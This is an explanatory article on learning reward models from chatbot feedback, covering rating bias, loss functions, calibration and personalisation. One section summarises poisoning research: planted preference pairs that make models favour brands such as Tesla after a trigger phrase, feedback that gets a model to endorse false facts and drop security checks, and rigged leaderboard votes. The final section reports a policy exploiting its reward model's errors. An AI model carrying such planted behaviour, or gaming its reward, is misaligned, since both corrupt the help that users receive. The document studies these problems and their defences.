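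Morandi and Viswanathan got closer by adding the assumptions that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, while allowing both figures to vary. Their estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. The test was favourable because the simulated satisfied users also rated 7% of the time on average.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company derive these assumptions from its numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down by supposing that about half of users are satisfied. In the example of 1,000 users, this would give satisfied and dissatisfied users the same rating rate, 3.2%. The central estimate would then be that 50% of users are satisfied, which is what the company supposed at the start.

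Better evidence has to come from outside the voluntary ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of human-labelled interactions. A company can also ask a random sample of users whether a response helped, since the people asked should resemble users as a whole.

Some people will ignore the question, but a high response rate limits how much they can skew the result. Suppose 70% answer, and 80% of those who answer are satisfied. If everyone who ignored the question was dissatisfied, the true share of satisfied users is 56%, and if they were all satisfied, it is 86%. The voluntary ratings in the earlier example are compatible with any share from 1.6% to 98.4%.

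Surveying users constantly would annoy them, so a company might survey only a few and use their answers to interpret everyone else's ratings. If the survey suggests that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 16 of the 1,000 give a thumbs-up, then about 2% of satisfied users give one. The company can use that rate to weight later ratings, but it should repeat the survey whenever it changes the buttons or attracts a different group of users.

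### Actions with no opposite

Some actions, such as copying a response, can show approval but have no matching action for disapproval. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a user may be happy with a response without copying it. People often copy useful factual answers but rarely copy friendly chat messages, even ones they enjoyed. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as bad will therefore score friendly conversation too low.

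The same mistake is possible with Love reactions. A label of 0 is correct if the model only has to predict whether a user will react with a heart, but it is misleading if developers treat the prediction as a measure of satisfaction.

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that the user liked a response and the probability that they would act on a response they liked, such as by copying it. If these are 60% and 10%, there is a 6% chance that the user copies the response and a 94% chance that they don't. The chance that they liked it but didn't copy it is 60% × 90%, or 54%. If the user doesn't copy the response, the probability that they liked it is therefore 54/94, or about 57%. ImplicitRM then trains on the response as 57% positive instead of wholly negative.

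The researchers tested this by hiding labels in three public datasets and simulating users' actions. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained, with 1 as a perfect score. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a model that treated inaction as disapproval scored 0.15. Standard inverse-propensity weighting also scored 0.15, because it still counted inaction as disapproval. ImplicitRM scored 0.52. On HelpSteer, the three scored 0.12, 0.06 and 0.31, respectively.

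These gains are large, but unknown rating rates are still a problem for the method. A 6% chance of copying could mean a 60% chance of approval and a 10% chance of acting on it, or the reverse, because the logs show only the product of the two. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but real logs don't show whether they are. They also tested only cases where 10% to 90% of liked responses led to an action, while live reactions can be far rarer.

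### Sampling conversations for annotators

Meta avoided much of this uncertainty in its work on AI characters by choosing which conversations annotators would label. Annotators can judge a conversation whether or not the user rated it, so the results don't depend on which users tend to leave ratings.

After filtering the logs for privacy and safety, Nie and colleagues used a language model to represent each prompt as a list of numbers, with similar prompts close together. They grouped the prompts and removed near-duplicates. Then they adjusted the sample by region, language, conversation length, user purpose, prompt quality and prompt difficulty. They matched some features to live traffic and set their own targets for others, such as the 3% limit on each character.

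These limits deliberately make the sample different from the traffic. A character with 20% of all conversations would supply at most 3% of the examples. But Meta knows both figures, so it could give that character's examples extra weight to estimate the quality of the whole product. The company has no such figures for voluntary ratings.

The annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more responses. They ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones, and answered questions about common faults. They were always asked whether the chatbot had refused a reasonable request and whether it had used a stock phrase. In a second type of task, annotators chatted with a character and judged its responses after each turn. Meta also filtered out some pairs based on differences in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't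 learn to favour messages just for being long or full of emojis.

Even with data balanced by language, the chatbot sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model also favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected more Hindi comparisons to correct the reward model and built training examples for the chatbot from its failures in live conversations. On a difficult test set, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

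Annotators disagree too, so Meta tested whether it needed several opinions on each pair of responses. Three people judged each pair. The team then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a single randomly chosen opinion for each pair. On test pairs with unanimous agreement, the two models were 70.9% and 71.0% accurate, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline.

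The same models scored only 59.0% and 60.2% when tested against single opinions, compared with 59.0% for the baseline. Noise in the single opinions hid most of the improvement. For judgements about engagement, then, one opinion per pair can be enough for training, but a test set needs several. Nie and colleagues caution that questions of fact may require stricter agreement in the training data as well.

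## Dishonest raters and how to limit their influence

Some people give false ratings on purpose. Any chatbot user can press the feedback buttons, and if the company trains on the ratings, each press slightly affects a model that everyone uses.

Careless users rate almost at random, and trolls deliberately mislabel responses on whatever topic they are discussing. A coordinated group, such as a marketing team with many accounts, can push ratings in an agreed direction. A single determined user can use hundreds of conversations to pursue one narrow goal, such as getting the chatbot to repeat a false claim about a company. A few determined people can do more harm than many careless ones because their ratings all push the same way, while random errors partly cancel out.

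### How much false feedback causes damage

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of a public preference dataset, then training reward models on the altered data. Swapping about 16% of pairs halved the average gap between the scores for chosen and rejected responses in a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took swaps in about 33% of pairs.

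Errors did much more damage in pairs with similar scores. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Accuracy is a poor way to detect such problems. When Wu swapped 10% of pairs at random, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

An earlier paper, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), tested deliberate attacks by adding preference pairs in which the "better" response praised or criticised a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. In one dataset, the added pairs equalled 4.6% of the original 44,000. Reward models trained on the original data preferred the planted response to a good ordinary one in 22% of tests, compared with 88% for those trained on the altered data. Training on the altered data did not change accuracy on ordinary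 pairs. Across two datasets, the attack also changed the policy in 18 of 24 cases after three rounds of best-of-N training.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, ran similar attacks on 22 models from 2024 or earlier. Larger models were not reliably safer. The team also varied the share of corrupted pairs from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often the trained model named the target after a prompt containing a set phrase. For Llama 3 8B and the target "Tesla", the results fitted this formula, where *f* is the fraction of responses naming Tesla and *r* is the corrupted fraction of the data:

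$$\ln f = 143r - 7.41$$

This formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no corrupted data, 0.5% when 1.5% of the data is corrupted, and 4.5% when 3% is. Removing half of the corrupted pairs can therefore prevent much more than half of the damage. By the same formula, corrupting 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of corrupted data can change a model dramatically.

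In both studies, the attacker could write the responses as well as choose the labels, whereas a chatbot's users can only write prompts and rate the chatbot's responses.

### Whether one user can change the chatbot for everyone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker with only the powers of an ordinary user. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the result. In most of their experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples came from the attacker. They then asked the trained model ordinary questions, without the attacker's prompts.

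The false feedback changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company relying on such tests would have missed the problem.

On open questions, 60% of the model's coding solutions skipped a standard security check. But the model did not repeat the invented facts or false news, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehoods 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily make a model favour something it already knows how to do than make it contradict what it knows.

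When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 of the attacker's examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They attribute this to ordinary ratings being mostly about other subjects, so that few contradict the false claim. They also cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) as evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. PoisonBench can't settle this, because Fu and colleagues raised the number and the share together. Hillel and colleagues' largest dataset was also tiny compared with the feedback a popular chatbot receives.

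The experiment doesn't show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot. The models were small, and the team had no access to companies' private safeguards. The team also mainly used KTO, which trains the policy directly on good and bad ratings, with no separate reward model. The effect seems to have been much weaker with DPO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although the team calls the two methods comparable.

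A separate reward model makes the effect of false labels on the policy harder to predict. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives how false labels change a reward model's training, but notes that the effect on the policy also depends on later choices, such as the KL penalty. A reward model can reward only responses that the policy writes. If a false claim appears in one of every 1,000 responses, best-of-four sampling has only a 0.4% chance of including it.

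### False votes on model-comparison sites

Public sites that rank models also let researchers study dishonest rating by replaying real votes and adding false ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with about 1.7 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The simulated attacker could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time. Moving the second-ranked model into first place took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. But the site picks models at random, so the attacker needed about 45,000 conversations to get 696 useful chances to vote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found more efficient strategies that raised a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. When the first study appeared, the site's developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

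Rankings can be fragile even without an attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that they could change which model ranked first by removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes, if they chose which ones to remove. A few votes can decide first place when two models are almost tied, so we can infer little from these figures about how many false ratings it would take to change a chatbot's behaviour.

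Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site, now called Arena, publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which lets outsiders look for problems. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking.

### Limits on each user

The simplest defence is to use at most a fixed number of ratings from each account in each round of training. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 100 false examples that swayed Hillel and colleagues' model. Requiring a login makes those accounts harder to get. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists similar measures at Chatbot Arena, including bot detection and a limit on votes from each internet address.

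Such measures can make an attack much more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* estimated that an attack on an unprotected site would cost about $440. If the site ignored votes on repeated prompts, each conversation would cost the attacker about $2.20 more, or $99,000 for 45,000 conversations.

These limits also discard ratings from honest users. Someone who uses a chatbot all day and carefully rates 50 responses would have 45 of those ratings ignored. A limit on ratings about the same subject would spare most heavy users, but not specialists. The company also has to link ratings to accounts, and people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. No limit of this kind stops 20 real people who have agreed on how to rate.

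### Trust scores

A company can also give less weight to users whose past ratings look unreliable. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simple task, training a model to recognise unsafe messages. Each simulated user labelled about 10 messages, and half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They then removed the labels that disagreed with the model and, in one variant, also removed everything from users who disagreed too often.

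| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 19% |
| Suspicious labels and users removed | 12% |
| All troll data removed, with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Looking at a user's overall record helped because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour. Ju and colleagues found the same in 527 user messages from BlenderBot 3, where scores that included a user's other messages identified poor messages better than scores based on single messages. They tested detection of bad messages, though, not false ratings.

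Of the examples that the best filter in the table removed, 46% were not the troll examples it was meant to catch. None of the filters helped against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and always labelled them safe. Most filters raised the error rate from 21% to between 28% and 38%. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had no way to learn that the labels were wrong.

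Trust scores also require a rating history, and most people rate very little. *am-ELO* (2025), which models the reliability of individual voters, used Chatbot Arena data with 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 votes per address. Its experiments excluded everyone with fewer than 50 votes. A company that trusted only established raters would use little feedback from new users.

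### Agreement between users

Another option is to count a complaint only when several unrelated users make it. This stops a lone attacker, but usually only one person sees each chatbot response, so the company has to group similar complaints about different responses. Complaints from people who speak a less common language or ask about unusual subjects may never count, because too few other users make similar ones.

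Companies can also look for users who vote unlike everyone else. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* tested a method that flags a user if an honest user would have less than a 1% chance of voting that unusually. It caught simple attackers but missed those who imitated ordinary voters. It would also flag about 1% of honest users. If 1,000 of a million users were attackers, it would flag about ten honest users for every attacker, even if it caught all 1,000.

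Giving more weight to whoever the chatbot serves worst can protect unusual users, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that it can also reward lying. Suppose Ana values response A at 0.5 and response B at 0.75, while Ben values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. The MaxMin-RLHF method chooses A, because A's lowest value is 0.5 and B's is 0.375. If Ana pretends that A is worthless to her, the method switches to B, which is better for her and worse for Ben. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats feedback collection as a problem of designing rules that still work when people try to manipulate them.

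### Limits on what feedback can change

Some defences try to limit the damage from false ratings that get through. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest training the reward model and the policy on data from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to choose among a corrupted policy's responses, it picked few that contained the attacker's target until most of them did. They estimate that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean policy already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its responses. To use this defence, a company needs a second, trusted source of data, and it can't train the policy to imitate responses just because users liked them.

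A company could also ask the old and new versions of the chatbot the same questions, look for factual claims that only the new one makes, and scan the code it writes for security flaws. Or it could use ratings only to adjust tone and rely on other evidence for facts. Both options slow down legitimate corrections, because a true report of recent news is also a claim that the old version didn't make. Hillel and colleagues recommend auditing feedback but leave testing defences to later work.

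Staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first, can catch broad changes before they reach everyone, but it is much less likely to catch narrow ones. If a false claim affects one conversation in a million, and the company uses the new version for 1% of its million daily conversations, the claim would appear about once every 100 days.

### Rare complaints that are correct

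Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot gives an outdated maximum dose for an uncommon drug. This complaint can look just like an attack to a filter, since it comes from a new account with no earlier ratings, contradicts hundreds of thumbs-up ratings and introduces a new factual claim.

A limit on each user would let the pharmacist's complaint through, but one rating would have little effect against hundreds. The pharmacist would have no rating history on which to base a trust score, and a model trained on the other ratings would predict that the complaint was wrong. A rule requiring agreement would discard it. The company might not notice the loss, because a test set of common questions is unlikely to include this drug.

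A check for new factual claims would at least flag the complaint, and the company could then hold it for review instead of deleting it. Another AI model may not be a good enough reviewer, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong judge often missed errors that a capable model had fixed only with a user's help. The reviewer needs outside evidence, such as the drug's official label. Checking every unusual complaint this way would be expensive, so a company might start with those about medicine, security and other subjects where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

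## Training objectives for ratings, choices and graded replies

Engineers train a reward model with a loss function, a formula that sets the penalty for wrong predictions. They choose the formula based on the form of the feedback. A choice between two responses is a comparison, a heart is a yes or no, and a complaint or thank-you can be turned into a grade.

### Choices between responses

Nie and colleagues train two kinds of preference model on their annotators' choices. Both start from Llama 3.1 70B, and both read the character's instructions and the conversation so far. The pointwise model also reads one response and outputs a score, *r*. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry penalty introduced earlier:

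$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The pairwise model takes both responses together as input and outputs one number, *s*, that rises with the predicted preference for response A over response B. The loss is −ln σ(*s*) if the annotator chose A and −ln(1 − σ(*s*)) if the annotator chose B. Meta's engineers randomised the position of the better response so that the model couldn't learn a position bias.

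On the test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the pairwise models, which take both responses as input, were 72–73% accurate, slightly better than the 71% for pointwise models. But a pairwise model doesn't score individual responses, so ranking 64 responses by comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons, while a pointwise model needs only 64 scores. Pairwise rankings can also be inconsistent, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Meta used the pointwise scores for reinforcement learning and both models to compare new versions of the chatbot, because a version that exploits one model's errors may not exploit the other's.

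The main weakness of pointwise scores is that, like all Bradley–Terry scores, they can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for prompts their chatbot handled badly. Choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores gave them four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations got lower scores.

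Suppose three responses to a long role-play prompt score −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9, and three responses to a short question score 3, 1 and −1. The role-play responses have a lower average, but all three may be good. The short question has a problem because some of its responses are much worse than others. Nie and colleagues therefore switched to prompts whose scores varied most, since this variation depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

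Some annotators also record how much better a response is, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores. Llama 2's developers tried requiring the preferred response's score to lead by three points for "significantly better", two for "better" and one for "slightly better", but chose these numbers by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the cut-offs from the data instead. If the learned cut-offs were 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a two-point lead would most likely mean "better".

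The gains over hand-set numbers were modest. Afsharrad and colleagues tested 12 combinations of training data, starting model and benchmark. Their best method had the highest average score in seven, and a method with hand-set numbers did so in four. In one comparison with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, their best method cut the number of wrongly ranked pairs from 433 to 282.

### Single reactions

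When a user sends a heart, there is usually no rejected response to compare with. Developers can then use binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -[s \ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p)]$$

Here *s* is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and *p* is the model's predicted probability of a reaction. If *p* is 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 when the user reacts and 0.22 when the user doesn't.

Han and colleagues used this loss to train P[Love], the model that predicts the probability that a response receives a Love reaction. They started from Llama 3 8B and replaced its output layer with a classifier. Each of the one million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response, and a label for whether the response received a Love reaction. Nie and colleagues trained most of their user signal models the same way, also usually with an 8-billion-parameter model.

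Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen response with a heart higher than a randomly chosen one without 85% of the time. The scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), so the model was not simply rewarding long responses.

A response that received a heart and one that didn't usually come from different conversations, so a model can rank many such pairs correctly by recognising the kind of request. Suppose half of all messages are companionship chats, where 0.19% of responses receive a heart, and half are coding help, where 0.01% do. A model that gave every companionship response the same score and every coding response a lower one would have an AUROC of about 0.73 without learning anything about which responses are good.

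A simple formula shows where the problem comes from. Suppose the odds of a positive reaction depend on the quality of the response, *q*, and on how readily people react to that kind of request, *b*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = q + b$$

When a user chooses between two responses to the same request, *b* is the same for both and cancels out, but it remains when the user rates a single response. For example, a mediocre role-play reply with *q* = 0 and *b* = 2 has an 88% chance of a thumbs-up, while an excellent answer to a tax question with *q* = 1 and *b* = 0 has a 73% chance.

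A model that learned both *b* and *q* perfectly would still rank responses to the same request correctly. But *b* is often easier to learn, and the model can greatly reduce its penalty by learning *b* and very little about *q*, as Meta's user signal models did.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on single reactions could choose between two responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired responses from Anthropic, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the gap shrank with more data.

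This result is encouraging, but the experiment removed the main difficulty, which is that hearts from real users are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. The team discarded responses at random, so every kind of request had about as many 1s as 0s, which made *b* the same everywhere.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid workers rated single responses from 1 to 5. A model given features of the text and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers suggest that some workers scored more generously than others, and they noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session. When the workers compared each response with the previous one, they preferred the current one 70% of the time, so order mattered too.

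### Graded replies

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on grades from 1, for an explicit rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. They used ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the grades. Training the model to predict the grade as an ordinary number would assume that the step from a rejection to a correction is as large as the step from interest to satisfaction.

WildReward reads the conversation, the latest request and the response. It outputs three probabilities, that the grade *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss applies binary cross-entropy to each and adds the results:

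$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[I_k \ln P(y>k) + (1-I_k)\ln(1-P(y>k))\big]$$

*I*ₖ is 1 if the true grade is above *k* and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to the grade being above 1, 2 and 3. If the true grade is 3, the penalty is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.7 − ln 0.8, or about 0.69. If the true grade is 1, the model's error is larger and the penalty rises to about 3.73.

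To get a single score, Peng and colleagues add the probabilities to the lowest grade:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

In the example, this gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8. The same probabilities imply a 10% chance of grade 1, 20% of grade 2, 50% of grade 3 and 20% of grade 4, and the probability-weighted average grade is also 2.8.

Adding the probabilities counts each step between grades as one point, which is the assumption that ordinal regression avoids. The difference between a rejection and a correction may matter much more to users than the difference between interest and thanks. Grades also depend on the kind of request, just as hearts do. Someone debugging code can see at once that an answer has failed and will complain, while someone disappointed by a poem may just leave.

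### Calibration and comparing scores across prompts

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Peng and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses from RM-Bench. They used half of the pairs to fit a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability, and tested the curve on the other half. WildReward's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points, a measure called expected calibration error, compared with 8.81 points for ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024.

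The two models differ in training data and starting model as well as loss function, so the comparison can't show that ordinal regression caused the improvement. The test also measured confidence about which of two responses is better, and a model can be well calibrated on that question but still wrong about how often users will be satisfied.

Good calibration lets a developer set aside doubtful cases. WildReward chose the better response in about 78% of all pairs. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half the total, accuracy rose to 87%. A developer could send the other half to a stronger model or a person.

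Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores were comparable across prompts. They collected 948 responses from WildChat conversations outside the training data, each with positive or negative user feedback, and measured how often a liked response scored above a disliked one. WildReward did significantly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs, as expected from the limits of Bradley–Terry scores.

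The test favoured WildReward, though, because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as WildReward's training data, while the other models had learned from different kinds of judgement. As with P[Love], some of the advantage may come from recognising requests that tend to attract complaints. Comparing liked and disliked responses to the same kind of request would be a stricter test. Peng and colleagues also removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal preference instead of a poor response, so their test left out many of the cases where users disagree.

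### More users, and users who disagree

A training set of a given size is more useful when its examples come from more people. Peng and colleagues built pairs of training sets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other. At each size, the reward model trained on data from more users did better on RM-Bench.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they trained a chatbot directly on responses rewritten to address users' complaints. Examples from 1,268 users gave better results than about as many examples from 10 users.

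Neither experiment shows why having more users helps. They bring more varied tastes, topics and writing styles, any of which could be the reason. RM-Bench treats one response in each pair as correct for everyone, so a better score doesn't mean that the model serves people with unusual preferences.

A single score can hide disagreement among users. In the earlier example, WildReward's probabilities gave a score of 2.8, with grade 3 the most likely. If all three probabilities were 0.6, the score would also be 2.8, but the model would predict that 40% of users reject the response and 60% are fully satisfied. A developer who looked only at the score would consider a response that most people find acceptable to be as good as one that divides them.

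Chatbot users differ in what they want. Jin and colleagues inferred the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 50% wanted long, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones. About 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted beginner-friendly ones. A reward model that does not distinguish between users would tend to favour long, expert-level answers for everyone.

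The harm can be more serious than an unwelcome style. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 of 100 students each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20 each gain 20 points, mentioning the grants produces a net gain of 320 points. But if each student chooses between a response that mentions the grants and one that doesn't, 80 choose the one that doesn't. Bradley–Terry training then gives that response a reward that is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

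If the 20 students gained only 2 points each, the vote would be the same, but mentioning the grants would produce a net loss of 40 points and the majority's choice would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average benefit when the data doesn't record who made each choice. Standard training instead ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins. This ranking identifies the response with the highest average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response.

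Ratings carry some information about how strongly people feel, but a fixed scale limits it. Suppose the wealthier students rate the response without the grants 4 and the one with them 3, while the poorer students rate them 1 and 5. Both responses average 3.4, so the majority loses its advantage, but the response with the larger total benefit still doesn't score higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving much more weight to strong preferences would give the people with the most extreme views the most influence.

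One way to make disagreement visible is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model outputs an average score, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A leads by one point and both spreads are 1, the probability is 76%. If both spreads are 3, it falls to 59%.

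Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model this information. When they trained on only one kind of judgement, differences between responses explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they mixed the two, the share fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that the judgements conflicted.

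They then scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises responses that divide people. On prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Another version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several score levels, preferred the harmful response 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But predicting a range doesn't show which users want which response.

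### Reward models conditioned on the user

A reward model can score the same reply differently for different users if its input includes information about the user. Jin and colleagues tested this using the histories of WildChat users. A language model read each user's past messages and wrote a "persona", a summary in up to five points of how that person liked a chatbot to respond.

For each request, Llama 3.1 8B generated 64 responses. Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored them with the persona as part of its input, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair for DPO. The team relied on the reward model's ability to apply a written description of a person's preferences, rather than training it on the users' feedback.

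For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained another chatbot on the same prompts with rewards that ignored the persona. They then had o3, an OpenAI model, compare each chatbot's responses with ChatGPT's original responses. The table shows how often each chatbot's responses won.

| Chatbot | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
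| Trained without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Trained with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the overall improvement came from the extra training rather than the personas. Adding personas raised the overall win rate by a further 3.4 percentage points and the win rate for personalisation by 8.3 points. On two standard benchmarks with no user histories, the chatbots trained with and without personas scored about the same on one measure from each benchmark, so personalisation did not reduce general ability on those measures.

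The test probably overstates how well the method serves real people. The judge generated its own persona for each user with the same instructions the researchers used in training, so an error in how a language model infers personas could affect both the training and the test. Ten human participants preferred the chatbot trained with personas to the original Llama in 74% of comparisons, but they did not compare it with the chatbot trained without personas, so their preference could come entirely from the general training.

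A summary also doesn't separate a person's taste from their circumstances. Jin and colleagues found that 84.5% of users preferred a serious tone, but many of them may have been using ChatGPT for work. The training data included only people with at least three conversations, so a new user, who has no history to summarize, would get the ordinary scores.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that personalises a chatbot by giving it stored notes, such as "when coding, use Python", without changing the chatbot's weights or a reward model. The system represents each user with two lists of numbers, one for lasting preferences and one for the current session. Words such as "thanks" or "incorrect" in the user's next message adjust these numbers, which help determine the notes the chatbot receives. In tests with simulated users,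 the system completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative that wrote summaries after each session, and it required less effort from the users.

The model that writes notes about users found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of the preferences it extracted were correct. Hao and colleagues accept these errors because later steps choose which notes to use, but the company would still store many false statements about its users.

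All such methods reduce users' privacy, because a company has to link conversations to a person and keep either the history or something derived from it. Hao and colleagues' system stores the original messages in which users revealed their preferences. Jin and colleagues' personas contain less, since they describe only how someone likes a chatbot to respond, but a model still has to read the person's past messages to write them. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work.

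Users can at least read, correct or delete a written persona, which would be much harder with a list of numbers. Deleting it would not undo any training that had already used it. The loss of privacy is also greatest where personalisation could help most. To show information about Pell Grants only to the students who need it, the college chatbot would have to ask about their family's income or infer it from what they write.

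## Updating the reward model as the chatbot changes

A reward model learns from conversations with particular versions of a chatbot. When developers train a new version, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from, and its accuracy usually falls. Developers therefore collect new labels and retrain it, anywhere from monthly to every few hours.

### Why a reward model goes stale

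Training changes what the chatbot writes. Suppose users prefer longer answers up to 200 words and like them less beyond that. If the first chatbot writes between 50 and 150 words, a simple reward model trained on its answers could learn that every extra word raises the score. That rule works for the first chatbot, but training with this reward model could produce a chatbot that writes 400 words, where the rule is wrong. More ratings of the first chatbot's answers wouldn't reveal the mistake. Statisticians call this difference between training data and later data *distribution shift*.

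*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the argument formally. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits human preferences on the first policy's responses stops being the best fit as the policy changes. It then gives the policy misleading feedback, so training may never reach the best policy. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, which is surely true of any real one.

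Training also favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this effect at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy with one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors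 specific to that model. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share.

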